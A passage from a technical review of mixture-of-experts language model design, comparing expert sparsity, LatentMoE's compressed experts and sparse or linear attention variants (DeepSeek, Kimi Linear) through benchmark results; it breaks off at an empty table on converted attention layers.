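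Splitting a fixed number of parameters among K experts makes the vectors narrower by a factor of √K. Once K exceeds roughly the square of the logarithm of the input length, the mixture-of-experts model is too narrow to solve the problem, though a dense model with the same total parameters still can.

The memory result concerns n random inputs with arbitrary yes-or-no labels. There are 2ⁿ ways to label them, so a dense model needs about n parameters to be able to store any labeling. An expert model also needs about n in total, but the router can send each expert only n/K of the inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the active parameters are then

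n/K + K × m

where m is the width of the vectors and the second term is the router. With a million inputs, vectors of 100 numbers and 100 experts, that is 20,000 active parameters instead of a million.

Experiments with 12-layer models matched the theory. When the models memorized a made-up phone book, the largest book they could recall with 90% accuracy depended on total parameters. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. When the models had to find shortest paths in graphs of 50 points, accuracy depended on active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

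Jelassi and colleagues also trained 20-layer models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. The expert models roughly matched dense models with the same total parameters on questions about world knowledge, but did worse on mathematics and common sense.

The theorem on reasoning concerns vector width, which is only one contributor to active parameters. Adding experts without narrowing the vectors doesn't make a model less able to solve the graph problem. The theory therefore explains why reasoning might stop improving as experts are added, but not why it would get worse.

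### More experts, worse mathematics

It did get worse in experiments at the Institute of Science Tokyo, reported in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025). The models had 16 layers, vectors of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, and 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2, 4, 8 or 16 ran on each token. Every model in the main experiment trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics.

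The team measured accuracy and task loss, which is the loss on the tokens of the correct answer alone. To measure memorization, they used TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description. For reasoning, they used GSM8K and a harder variant, GSM-Plus.

Adding experts without changing the number that run for each token kept lowering pretraining loss and improving scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. On the mathematics tests, task loss fell at first and then rose. Accuracy on GSM8K could also decline, even as pretraining loss improved. Models with more active parameters reached a lower task loss before it began to rise.

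Among models with equal active parameters, sparser models did better on all four tests when that number was small. When it was large, they still did better on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, but denser models did better at mathematics. A separate set of models showed the same reversal on Python programming tests. However, those models were trained on their code data four times, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that expert models overfit more to repeated data than dense ones do. Repetition may therefore explain part of the programming result.

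Nakamura and colleagues attribute the mathematics results to active computation and the number of training tokens per total parameter. Among models with the same total parameters, those that ran more experts reasoned better. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter, while knowledge scores kept improving as the ratio fell. When a model has more experts, each one trains on a smaller share of the text, which may be enough to store facts but too little to learn a procedure.

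The figure of 20 needs care, because all the models in the main experiment had the same amount of text. For them, 20 tokens per parameter always means about 6 billion total parameters, so the experiment can't show whether the ratio or the size itself matters. The team trained just one model for longer, a 16-expert model with roughly 7 billion total parameters:

| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
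|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

The score on factual questions nearly doubled, while the mathematics scores rose by only 3 to 5 points. If reasoning is what needs more text, the mathematics scores should have gained the most. The team attributes the result to a shortage of good mathematical text. By its figures, mathematics made up only about 7% of the larger collection, compared with 26% of the smaller one. The kind of text evidently matters as much as the number of tokens per parameter.

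Even if the figure of 20 is right, current models don't necessarily have too many experts. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 22 tokens per total parameter. Kimi K2 trained on 15, and K2.5's second pretraining raised that to about 30. Nakamura and colleagues expect the best sparsity for reasoning to rise when more text is available.

The learning rate is another possible cause of the decline. In tests of models with 16 experts, those with the same pretraining loss reasoned better if they had trained at a lower learning rate, while their knowledge scores barely changed. The main experiment used one learning rate for every model, but Tian and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models train best at a slightly lower rate than dense ones. Some of the sparse models may therefore have trained at an unsuitable rate.

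All three studies compared models with equal pretraining loss, and their results differ:

| Study | Sparser models on knowledge | Sparser models on reasoning or reading |
|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Better | About the same |
| Abnar and colleagues | About the same | Worse on reading comprehension |
| Nakamura and colleagues | About the same | Worse on mathematics |

In each row, sparser models do relatively better on knowledge than on the other kind of task. This is decent evidence that the two kinds of task differ, although the categories are loose. Nakamura and colleagues classify HellaSwag as memorization, while Jelassi and colleagues classify it as commonsense reasoning.

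### Reinforcement learning and more attempts

Most of these comparisons used base models, and later training or extra computation during use might remove the difference. To test both possibilities, Nakamura and colleagues first trained their models on GSM8K problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each problem several times and learns from the answers that score above the group's average. Separately, they had each model answer every test problem 128 times and took the most common answer.

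Both methods raised scores, but mathematics results still rose and then fell as experts were added. Training on a different set of mathematics problems gave the same pattern. Running more experts in testing than in training didn't help either.

Two results in the appendix make this less conclusive. With more attempts per problem, the decline gradually eased in models that ran eight experts but became steeper in models that ran two. When the team removed GSM8K problems and their synthetic variants from the pretraining text, the pattern stayed the same before reinforcement learning but changed somewhat after it. They left the explanation to later work.

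The tests were also small by current standards. Reinforcement learning lasted 105 steps, and answers in the voting test were capped at 1,024 tokens, whereas Kimi K2.5 uses about 25,000 tokens on a competition problem. The results show that a little reinforcement learning and majority voting don't remove the penalty, but they are much weaker evidence about models that have learned to reason at length.

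### A dense and a sparse model with the same training text

A more recent comparison comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. It describes a family of six open models, two of which have nearly the same total parameter count but very different active counts. The dense 32B model uses about 32 billion parameters on each token, and the 36B-A4B model about 4.7 billion, not counting embeddings and the output matrix. Both trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, in different orders, and then went through the same stages of further training without reinforcement learning.

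If the hypothesis holds, they should know about equally much, and the dense model should reason much better.

| Test | Dense 32B | 36B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers (facts) | 18.2% | 18.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 37.9% | 38.9% |
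| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service with tools) | 24.1% | 26.8% |

A sevenfold difference in active parameters barely changed factual accuracy, as predicted. The prediction about reasoning does not hold up well, because the dense model leads by at most 4 points and is behind on two tests, even though it needed about seven times as much pretraining computation.

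This contradicts a strong form of the hypothesis, in which active parameters set a firm limit on reasoning, but is compatible with a weaker one. The sparse model had ample training text, at about 590 tokens per total parameter, and writing out long reasoning could make up for doing less computation on each token. Its attention layer is also different, routing each token to 4 of 64 small networks that compute its value vector, so better attention might be partly offsetting the effect of having fewer active parameters.

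In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, task loss loosely followed validation loss for models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters, with no obvious split between kinds of task. But accuracy was near chance on every task except HellaSwag, so these models were probably too weak for a difference in reasoning to appear.

### K2-Horizon and Inkling

The largest model in the family, K2-Horizon 375B-A23B, seems to illustrate the split. Among the five open models that *K2-Horizon* compares, this one ranks first on two tests of agentic work and coding and second on several others. But on factual accuracy it is far behind Inkling, which has 975 billion total and 41 billion active parameters.

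| Test | K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (long tasks with many tools) | 65.3% | 45.5% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about code) | 48.4% | 25.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.0% | 31.9% |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 23.0% | 41.6% |

Inkling's larger total parameter count could explain its lead on facts. But the two models are level on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, even though Inkling's larger number of active parameters should, by the same logic, give it an advantage in reasoning. Nemotron 3 Ultra has even more active parameters, 55 billion, and scores lower than both models on these tests.

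How often a model declines to answer also affects its factual accuracy. The K2 Team trained one copy of K2-Horizon to follow instructions and to abstain when unsure, then merged its weights with those of four other specialists. The paper also reports the share of questions each model declined among those it didn't answer correctly, which is enough to calculate the rest:

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among questions answered |
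|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 375 | 23.0% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 54% |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 | 16.7% | 15.3% | 68.0% | 52% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 | 22.6% | 23.0% | 54.4% | 50% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 | 24.3% | 19.9% | 55.8% | 55% |
| Inkling | 975 | 41.6% | 39.5% | 18.9% | 51% |

Inkling answered almost twice as many questions as K2-Horizon, and about the same share of its answers were correct. Some of the 18.6-point gap therefore reflects how readily each model guesses. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because if K2-Horizon answered as many questions as Inkling, it would have to get 48% of the additional ones right to catch up. That is nearly its accuracy on the questions it did answer, which were presumably easier for it.

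GLM-5.2 has twice K2-Horizon's total parameters and declines to answer about as often, but its accuracy is only 1.3 points higher, so size alone doesn't explain the scores. Training text may also matter. The K2-Horizon family's pretraining data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, many of them worked solutions in mathematics and code, and such text may contain fewer obscure facts than ordinary web pages.

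Comparing models within the K2-Horizon family avoids some of these problems. The 32B, 36B-A4B and 375B-A23B models each answered about 43% of the questions, and 42%, 43% and 54% of those answers were right, respectively. A tenfold increase in total parameters therefore came with a clear but modest gain in knowledge. But the largest model also had five times as many active parameters as the 36B model, was pretrained on less text and was trained differently afterwards, so this is still not a controlled experiment.

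### How averages hide the difference

K2-Horizon 375B-A23B and Inkling also have similar average scores despite large differences on individual tests. Eight tests in version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index have percentage scores, if AA-Omniscience is scored only by its share of correct answers. With equal weights, K2-Horizon averages 46.7% and Inkling 46.2%, but K2-Horizon is 15 points ahead on command-line tasks and almost 19 points behind on factual knowledge.

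Controlled experiments have the same problem, as Ling-mini-beta's uneven scores showed. In Nakamura and colleagues' models, adding experts could raise TriviaQA scores while lowering GSM8K scores, so the average of the two might barely change.

The choice of tests can also decide which model scores higher. K2-Horizon's lead over Inkling grows from half a point to five points if their averages include a ninth score, for declining questions instead of answering them wrongly. An index with many factual questions will tend to favor models with more total parameters, and one of mostly agentic tasks will give more weight to training for those tasks.

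## LatentMoE: compressing what experts receive to afford more of them

A developer can fit more experts into the same memory by making each one narrower or by shortening the vector it receives. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer from NVIDIA that compresses a token's vector before the experts work on it. This makes every expert smaller, so the layer can store and run more of them with nearly the same total parameters, active parameters and computation. Comparing it with an ordinary layer therefore shows what expert design can contribute by itself.

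### How the layer works

The size of an ordinary expert depends on the model's full width, d, and the expert's own width, m. Developers usually make experts smaller by reducing m. LatentMoE leaves m alone and shortens the expert's input and output from d numbers to a smaller width, ℓ. For each token:

1. The router reads the full vector and chooses the experts.
2. A matrix that all the experts share, W↓, compresses the vector from d numbers to ℓ.
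3. The system sends the short vector to the processors that hold the chosen experts, and each expert returns ℓ numbers.
4. The layer multiplies these outputs by the router's scores and adds them up.
5. A second shared matrix, W↑, expands the sum back to d numbers.

Any shared expert still works at full width. In the notation used earlier for DeepSeek-V3, the output is

y = x + S(x) + W↑ Σ gᵢEᵢ(W↓x)

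Compressing before sending reduces the traffic between processors, and adding before expanding means that W↑ is applied once per token instead of once per expert. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which documents NVIDIA's training software, puts the two matrices in the same places.

The drawback is that all the routed experts in a layer receive the same ℓ numbers, so none of them can use a detail that W↓ discards. The shared expert still can, and so can later layers, because the layer adds its output to x instead of replacing x.

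### What compression saves

Each matrix in an ordinary expert has d × m weights, and in LatentMoE it has ℓ × m. The vectors that travel between processors shrink from d numbers to ℓ. Both costs therefore fall by the same factor, α = d/ℓ. For a layer that stores N experts and runs K of them:

| | Ordinary layer | Compressed, same experts | Compressed, α times as many experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored, per expert matrix | N × d × m | N × ℓ × m | αN × ℓ × m = N × d × m |
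| Weights run on one token | K × d × m | K × ℓ × m | αK × ℓ × m = K × d × m |
| Numbers sent per token, each way | K × d | K × ℓ | αK × ℓ = K × d |

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives the dimensions of a real example with ℓ = d/4. Its experts have two matrices each.

| | Ordinary layer | LatentMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers an expert receives | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Expert's own width | 2,688 | 2,688 |
| Weights per expert | 22.0 million | 5.5 million |
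| Experts run and stored | 6 of 128 | 22 of 512 |
| Expert weights stored | 2.82 billion | 2.82 billion |
| Expert weights run on one token | 132 million | 121 million |
| Numbers sent per token, each way | 24,576 | 22,528 |

Fourfold compression would allow 24 active experts, but NVIDIA used 22. Leaving out two saves 11 million active weights per layer, which roughly offsets the 8.4 million in the two shared matrices and the 1.6 million added by the larger router.

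Sending vectors can take longer than the experts' arithmetic when a server processes many tokens at once. For Qwen3 235B-A22B on 64 of NVIDIA's GB200 processors, Elango and colleagues calculate that sending takes nine times as long as the arithmetic. Their formula counts only one of the three matrices in each expert, so sending should still take longer, but only by a factor of about three.

LatentMoE runs slightly slower than an ordinary layer of the same size. On two H100 processors, it generated 12% fewer tokens per second with one request at a time. With 4 to 128 simultaneous requests, it ranged from 6% slower to 4% faster.

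### Results at nearly equal cost

Elango and colleagues describe experiments with up to 95 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens, but they reached these maximums in different models. They trained transformers with about 95 billion total parameters on 300 billion tokens, and models with about 73 billion total parameters on a trillion tokens. The 73-billion-parameter models replace most attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size state, as linear attention does.

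Each test has three models. The first uses ordinary experts, and the second is LatentMoE as described above. The third stores the same 512 small experts as the second but runs only six of them.

| | 95B ordinary | 95B LatentMoE | 95B LatentMoE, six run | 73B ordinary | 73B LatentMoE | 73B LatentMoE, six run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
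| Active parameters (billions) | 8.47 | 8.44 | 5.62 | 8.09 | 8.02 | 5.91 |
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3% | 34.9% | 34.8% | 48.3% | 52.9% | 51.3% |
| MMLU | 59.0% | 62.2% | 61.1% | 70.1% | 72.1% | 71.3% |
| Programming | 40.3% | 41.5% | 40.7% | 52.0% | 55.1% | 53.1% |
| Mathematics | 64.4% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 78.3% | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| Common sense | 74.3% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 80.8% |

With equal compute, LatentMoE gained an average of 2.3 points in the larger models and 2.4 in the smaller ones. More than 40% of the combined gain comes from MMLU-Pro, and some of the other differences are under a point and may be due to chance. However, LatentMoE used training settings tuned for the ordinary 95-billion-parameter model, so tuning them for LatentMoE might widen its lead.

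At 95 billion parameters, the version that runs six experts matched the ordinary model's loss on the same text with a third fewer active parameters. That implies a scaling efficiency, or gain per unit of computation, of about 1.5. But it scored slightly lower than the ordinary model on mathematics and common sense in both tests, so the saving doesn't apply equally to every ability.

The paper's estimate of the gain per parameter is much less certain. The paper predicts that a trillion-parameter LatentMoE version of Kimi K2 would perform like an ordinary version with 1.35 trillion. The team based this on a line fitted to the MMLU scores of six dense Qwen3 models, which they used to convert scores into model sizes. The largest of those models has 32 billion parameters, and nobody trained the trillion-parameter LatentMoE version.

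In NVIDIA's simulations, the 1.35-trillion-parameter model is also 1.24 to 3.46 times slower to serve. The team built it by raising the number of layers from 61 to 80, which also adds attention computation. Adding experts instead would probably slow serving less.

### More combinations, or better-shaped experts?

Added parameters can't explain LatentMoE's gains, since its total parameter count is at most 0.4% higher and its active count is slightly lower. Elango and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the number of possible expert combinations per layer, which rises from 5.4 billion when choosing 6 of 128 experts to about 2 × 10³⁸ when choosing 22 of 512.

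But LatentMoE also runs more hidden units on each token, which are the m numbers an expert computes between its matrices. Six ordinary experts have 16,128 hidden units in total, and 22 compressed ones have 59,136. Each unit in a compressed expert reads a quarter as many inputs, so the total compute is about the same.

The version with six running experts helps separate the two effects, because it has 24 trillion combinations but only 16,128 hidden units. It achieved almost all of the MMLU-Pro gain at 95 billion parameters (5.5 of 5.7 points) and two-thirds of it at 73 billion. In mathematics, it lost 0.8 and 1.3 points, and those losses became gains only when more experts ran. This fits the earlier evidence that a larger pool of experts mainly helps knowledge, although MMLU-Pro also tests reasoning.

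Another experiment, on a 16-billion-parameter model, doesn't separate the effect of combinations from that of parameter count. Compressing the vectors fourfold without adding experts clearly raised the loss, and quadrupling the number of experts brought it back down. The model without extra experts stored only a quarter of the expert weights, which reduced its total to roughly 5 billion parameters, and that reduction alone could explain the result.

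The cleanest separation comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, a study from Tencent and Xiamen University. They varied the shape and number of experts while keeping model size and computation nearly constant. Four of their arrangements at each size form a small grid of losses:

| Model size | Experts run and stored | Full-width input | Half-width input, twice the hidden units |
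|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 8 of 256 | 2.2487 | 2.2385 |
| 3.4 billion | 16 of 512 | 2.2462 | 2.2299 |
| 8 billion | 8 of 256 | 2.1105 | 2.1047 |
| 8 billion | 16 of 512 | 2.1167 | 2.1038 |

Moving from left to right changes the shape of the experts but not the number of combinations, and it lowers the loss in every row, by 0.006 to 0.016. Moving down at a given size adds combinations without changing the number of hidden units. This lowers the loss in both columns for the 3.4-billion model, but for the 8-billion model it raises the loss in one column and barely changes it in the other. The loss varied by only about 0.001 across repeated runs of the base model.

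Reshaping the experts therefore seems to improve models more reliably than adding combinations, though extra combinations help in some cases. The grid covers only twofold compression and models trained on 20 to 40 billion tokens, so the relative benefits could differ in NVIDIA's larger models.

The gains in this study are also modest. From the top left to the bottom right of each grid, the loss falls by 0.8% in the smaller model and 0.3% in the larger one. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, these reductions are equivalent to about 18% and 7% more training computation, much less than NVIDIA's factor of 1.5.

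Wang and colleagues found average benchmark gains of 1.1 to 1.2 points with twofold compression and 0.8 to 0.9 with fourfold, over three training runs each. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for text and images, found smaller gains. In a test on 200 billion tokens, twofold compression with twice as many experts added 0.2 points on text and 0.4 on images. It also slowed training by 27%, because the team hadn't optimized its code for the new layer. The team kept ordinary experts.

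### How far to compress

Elango and colleagues tested how far they could compress expert inputs in their 16-billion-parameter model, adding experts to keep total parameters constant. Quality held steady at up to fourfold compression, so they used that ratio in the larger models.

Wang and colleagues measured the cost of going too far. They kept the number of weights in each expert constant, so a narrower input meant a wider expert. These are the results for their 8-billion model with 16 of 512 experts running:

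| Compression | Input width × expert's own width | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,280 × 256 | 2.1167 |
| 2 times | 640 × 512 | 2.1038 |
| 2.2 times | 576 × 576 | 2.1024 |
| 4 times | 320 × 1,024 | 2.1108 |
| 8 times | 160 × 2,048 | 2.1423 |

Eightfold compression is clearly worse than none, and lost parameters can't be the reason. The paper's explanation is that an expert can respond to small changes in its input in at most min(ℓ, m) independent directions. With a fixed number of weights, this limit is highest when the widths ℓ and m are equal. This explanation is incomplete, because swapping the widths can change the loss without changing the limit.

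Wang recommends keeping the input width within about 40% of the expert's width. NVIDIA's experts, at 1,024 by 2,688, are well outside that range. In Wang's experiments, experts with similar proportions had a loss 0.002 to 0.013 higher than those with the best shape, so NVIDIA may have compressed the input further than was ideal for quality.

The best amount of compression also depends on the layer. Vectors in the early layers vary in fewer independent directions, which suggests that they can tolerate more compression. Giving the first five expert layers of the 8-billion-parameter model narrower inputs than the other ten lowered the loss to 2.0956, compared with about 2.104 when all the layers used the same design, whichever of the two designs they shared. Reversing the arrangement raised the loss to 2.109. At this size, choosing the compression layer by layer reduced the loss slightly more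 than the original switch to LatentMoE had.

### Nemotron 3 and other models

NVIDIA uses LatentMoE in the two larger models of its Nemotron 3 family, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The smallest, Nano, uses standard experts.

| | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 120.6 | 550 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 12.7 | 55 |
| Compression | 4,096 to 1,024 | 8,192 to 2,048 |
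| Expert's own width | 2,688 | 5,120 |
| Experts run and stored | 22 of 512 | 22 of 512 |
| Training tokens | 25 trillion | 20 trillion |

Super's routed experts have the same dimensions as those tested in the 73-billion-parameter model, so the controlled result applies to Super more directly than most small experiments apply to a released model. The main uncertainty is whether the advantage lasts when the model is trained on 25 times as much text. Ultra has the same number of experts as Super, but each one is almost four times as large.

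The finished models' scores can't settle this, because both models also use Mamba layers and multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once. In a separate NVIDIA experiment, multi-token prediction alone raised the MMLU-Pro score by 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 to 5.7 for LatentMoE. Training data can matter just as much. Another Nemotron model gained 1.8 points on MMLU-Pro and 11 on GPQA from adding synthetic questions, modeled on benchmark training sets, to its last 100 billion training tokens.

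Other companies have adopted the design with less compression. Raschka's *Latent MoE* lists Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open and Marin's model as compressing by a factor of two. Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 compresses by slightly more than that, from 6,652 to 3,072, according to Lockwood's notes.

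## Replacing attention while the experts stay the same

LatentMoE changes the experts but not the attention. DeepSeek and Moonshot have each instead replaced the attention in a mixture-of-experts model while keeping the same experts and nearly the same parameter counts. DeepSeek's scores barely changed, and its model needed far fewer computing resources to process long texts. Moonshot's model also needed fewer resources to run, and its scores rose a little.

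### How DeepSeek's indexer works

In DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, every new token's query is compared with every earlier token. V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, adds a small unit called the indexer, which picks 2,048 earlier tokens for attention to read. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes this as the only change to the architecture. For the current token t and an earlier token s, the indexer computes

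I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) × max(0, qⱼ(t) · k(s))

The sum runs over a small number of heads. Each head has a short query qⱼ and a weight wⱼ, both computed from the current token, and all heads share one key k for the earlier token. Negative dot products count as zero, so if two heads have weights of 0.5 and 2 and dot products of 3 and −1, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 1.5. The model's usual latent attention then runs on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

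DeepSeek trained the indexer in two stages, starting from the base model of V3.1-Terminus:

1. For 2.1 billion tokens, the model kept full attention with all its weights frozen, and only the indexer learned. Its target was the full attention pattern, summed over the heads and rescaled to add up to one.
2. For another 944 billion tokens, the model read only the selected tokens and all the weights trained. The main model learned from predicting the next token, while the indexer went on learning to match the attention weights among the selected tokens.

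### Nearly equal scores at a lower cost

After that, V3.2-Exp went through the same later training as its predecessor. DeepSeek published results on 14 tests, including these:

| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 38.5% | 40.1% | +1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 36.7% | 37.7% | +1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.4% | 89.3% | +0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
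| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 68.4% | 67.8% | −0.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.7% | 79.9% | −0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.7% | 19.8% | −1.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 86.1% | 83.6% | −2.5 |

V3.2-Exp scored higher on seven of the 14 tests, lower on six and the same on one. Over the 13 tests with percentage scores, the average change was −0.1 points. The largest drop, on HMMT, was equivalent to less than one problem out of 30. The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent* reports that the gaps disappear when the two models use similar numbers of tokens, so shorter answers are a likelier cause than missed context. On AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher.

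One weakness of the comparison is that the second stage gave V3.2-Exp 944 billion tokens of training that V3.1-Terminus never had, about 6% as much text as V3's original pretraining. This could have hidden a small drop in performance. Z.ai's experience makes that less likely. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the company switched its 744-billion-parameter model to the same kind of attention with only 20 billion tokens of sparse training. It then fine-tuned the sparse-attention and full-attention versions on the same data, and they matched in training loss and on benchmarks.

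The saving is large at long context. With DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, full latent attention takes about 1.7 trillion operations to generate a token at position 100,000, 23 times as many as the active weights take. Attending to only 2,048 tokens takes about 35 billion. The indexer still scores all 100,000, but scoring a token takes much less computation than full attention to it. For each new token, attention reads 0.14 gigabytes of cache instead of 7, and the indexer also reads its own keys. The cache doesn't shrink, because a later token may need any earlier one.

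DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it released the model. Prices also reflect business decisions, but *GLM-5* reports a similar reduction in processor time, which halved for contexts of 128,000 tokens.

In this case, the change in attention lowers cost but does not directly improve capability. Selection gives the model no information that full attention lacked, and the scores show that little was lost. If a later model with this attention scores ten points higher, the gain must come from something else, though the money saved may have helped pay for it.

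### Kimi Linear's fixed-size state

Sparse attention stores every earlier token but reads only a few. In linear attention, each head instead combines the earlier tokens into a matrix, called the state, whose size stays fixed as the text gets longer. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) introduced a version called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) in a model with 48 billion total parameters, 3 billion of them active. KDA's keys and values have 128 numbers each, so each head's state has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers.

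The state works as a lookup table that maps keys to values. For each new token, with key k, value v and query q, a head does the following:

1. It fades the old contents by multiplying each row of the state by its own number between 0 and 1.
2. It looks up the value that the faded state gives for k.
3. It subtracts this from v to get the error, and writes a fraction β of the error back into the state under k.
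4. It looks up q in the updated state, and the result is the head's output.

In one line, with α for the fading factors, the update is

S ← (I − βkkᵀ) Diag(α) S + βkvᵀ

and the output is Sᵀq. Suppose keys have two numbers and values have one, and the state holds 4 under the key (1, 0) and 2 under (0, 1). A token arrives with key (1, 0), value 10, fading factors of 0.5 and 1, and β = 0.75. Fading turns the 4 into 2, the error is 8, and the head adds 6, so the state now holds 8 and 2. The simplest form of linear attention would have added 10 to 4 and stored 14, which matches neither value.

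Gated DeltaNet, an older layer, follows the same steps but uses a single fading factor per head. With a factor of 0.5, it would have halved the second entry too, although the new token was unrelated to that entry. KDA's separate factors let a head fade some entries and keep others.

A state of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so Moonshot follows every three KDA layers with one layer of full latent attention. Only the full layers have a cache that grows with the text, which makes the cache up to 75% smaller. At a million tokens, Kimi Linear generates text up to six times as fast as a version with full attention throughout. The two process prompts of up to 16,000 tokens at about the same speed, but Kimi Linear is 2.9 times as fast at a million.

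Moonshot chose the ratio by training small models with the same amount of computation. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| KDA layers for each full layer | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

Models with one and three KDA layers per full-attention layer differ by only 0.002 in validation loss, so efficiency is the better reason for choosing three. With 15 KDA layers per full-attention layer, the model does worse on validation text than with no KDA at all.

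### The same recipe with different attention

For the main comparison, Moonshot trained three versions of the 48-billion-parameter model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The versions have the same experts and nearly the same number of parameters but use different attention.

| Test | Full latent attention | Gated DeltaNet, three to one | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, base model | 47.2% | 47.9% | 51.0% |
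| TriviaQA, base model | 68.9% | 70.1% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K, base model | 83.7% | 81.7% | 83.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, instruction-tuned | 57.1% | 58.6% | 62.1% |
| EvalPlus (programming), instruction-tuned | 62.6% | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| RULER (finding items in a long text), 128,000 tokens | 81.3% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| LongBench v2, 128,000 tokens | 36.1% | 32.6% | 35.0% |
| Average of eight long-context scores | 52.2% | 51.2% | 54.5% |

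Among the base models, Kimi Linear beat full attention on 13 of 14 short-context tests and tied on the other, with an average lead of 1.6 points. After instruction tuning, it won 10 of 12 tests by an average of 1.1 points. At long context, it won five of eight tests. These results are good, but the paper's abstract overstates them by claiming a sizeable margin on every task.

In a separate experiment with models of 0.65 to 1.7 billion active parameters, *Kimi Linear* also reports better scaling efficiency than full latent attention. The team tuned the learning rate and other settings for full attention and reused them for KDA, so tuning them separately might widen the advantage. The earlier test of ratios gives a rough idea of the advantage's size, since using three KDA layers for each full-attention layer lowered the loss by about 1% compared with full attention alone. Under the scaling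 law of Kaplan and colleagues, that is equivalent to roughly a quarter more training computation, about half of what NVIDIA's results implied for LatentMoE.

Here attention seems to be a direct source of capability, though two details make the size of its effect uncertain. The first is how the full attention layers represent the order of tokens. Kimi Linear gives those layers no position information and leaves order to the KDA layers. A version with the usual position encoding averaged 51.8 at long context, slightly below full attention's 52.2, so the whole long-context advantage depends on removing the encoding. Removing it may also cause problems. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that a variant without the encoding was much more likely to generate text endlessly after later training, so Alibaba kept the encoding.

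The optimizer could also explain Kimi Linear's lead. Moonshot trained all three versions with a form of Muon, which adjusts whole weight matrices at once. Z.ai found that latent attention underperformed with Muon until the team changed Muon to treat each head's matrices separately. That change raised three of four test scores by 2 to 3 points and lowered the fourth by 1. If Moonshot's training had the same problem, it would have hurt the full-attention version most. The effect Z.ai measured is about as large as Kimi Linear's average lead.

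Alibaba's own test supports a direct gain from mixing in linear layers. The team trained three models with 25 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, each on 480 billion tokens, and averaged nine benchmarks:

| Attention | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full in every layer | 49.9% |
| Sliding-window in three of every four layers | 51.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers | 53.8% |

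The gain of 3.9 points from Gated DeltaNet is much larger than in Moonshot's base models, where the same kind of layer added an average of 0.5 points. Even the sliding-window model, whose windowed layers see 128 tokens, beat full attention. Since such different replacements both improved the results, the gains may reflect a weak full-attention baseline as much as the benefits of linear attention. The paper warns that its results don't isolate the component responsible.

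### Cases where quality fell

Other teams lost quality with cheaper attention, mostly at long context. *GLM-5* describes converting half the layers of an existing 9-billion-parameter model and training it on another 190 billion tokens. These are its scores on RULER:

| Attention in the converted layers | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
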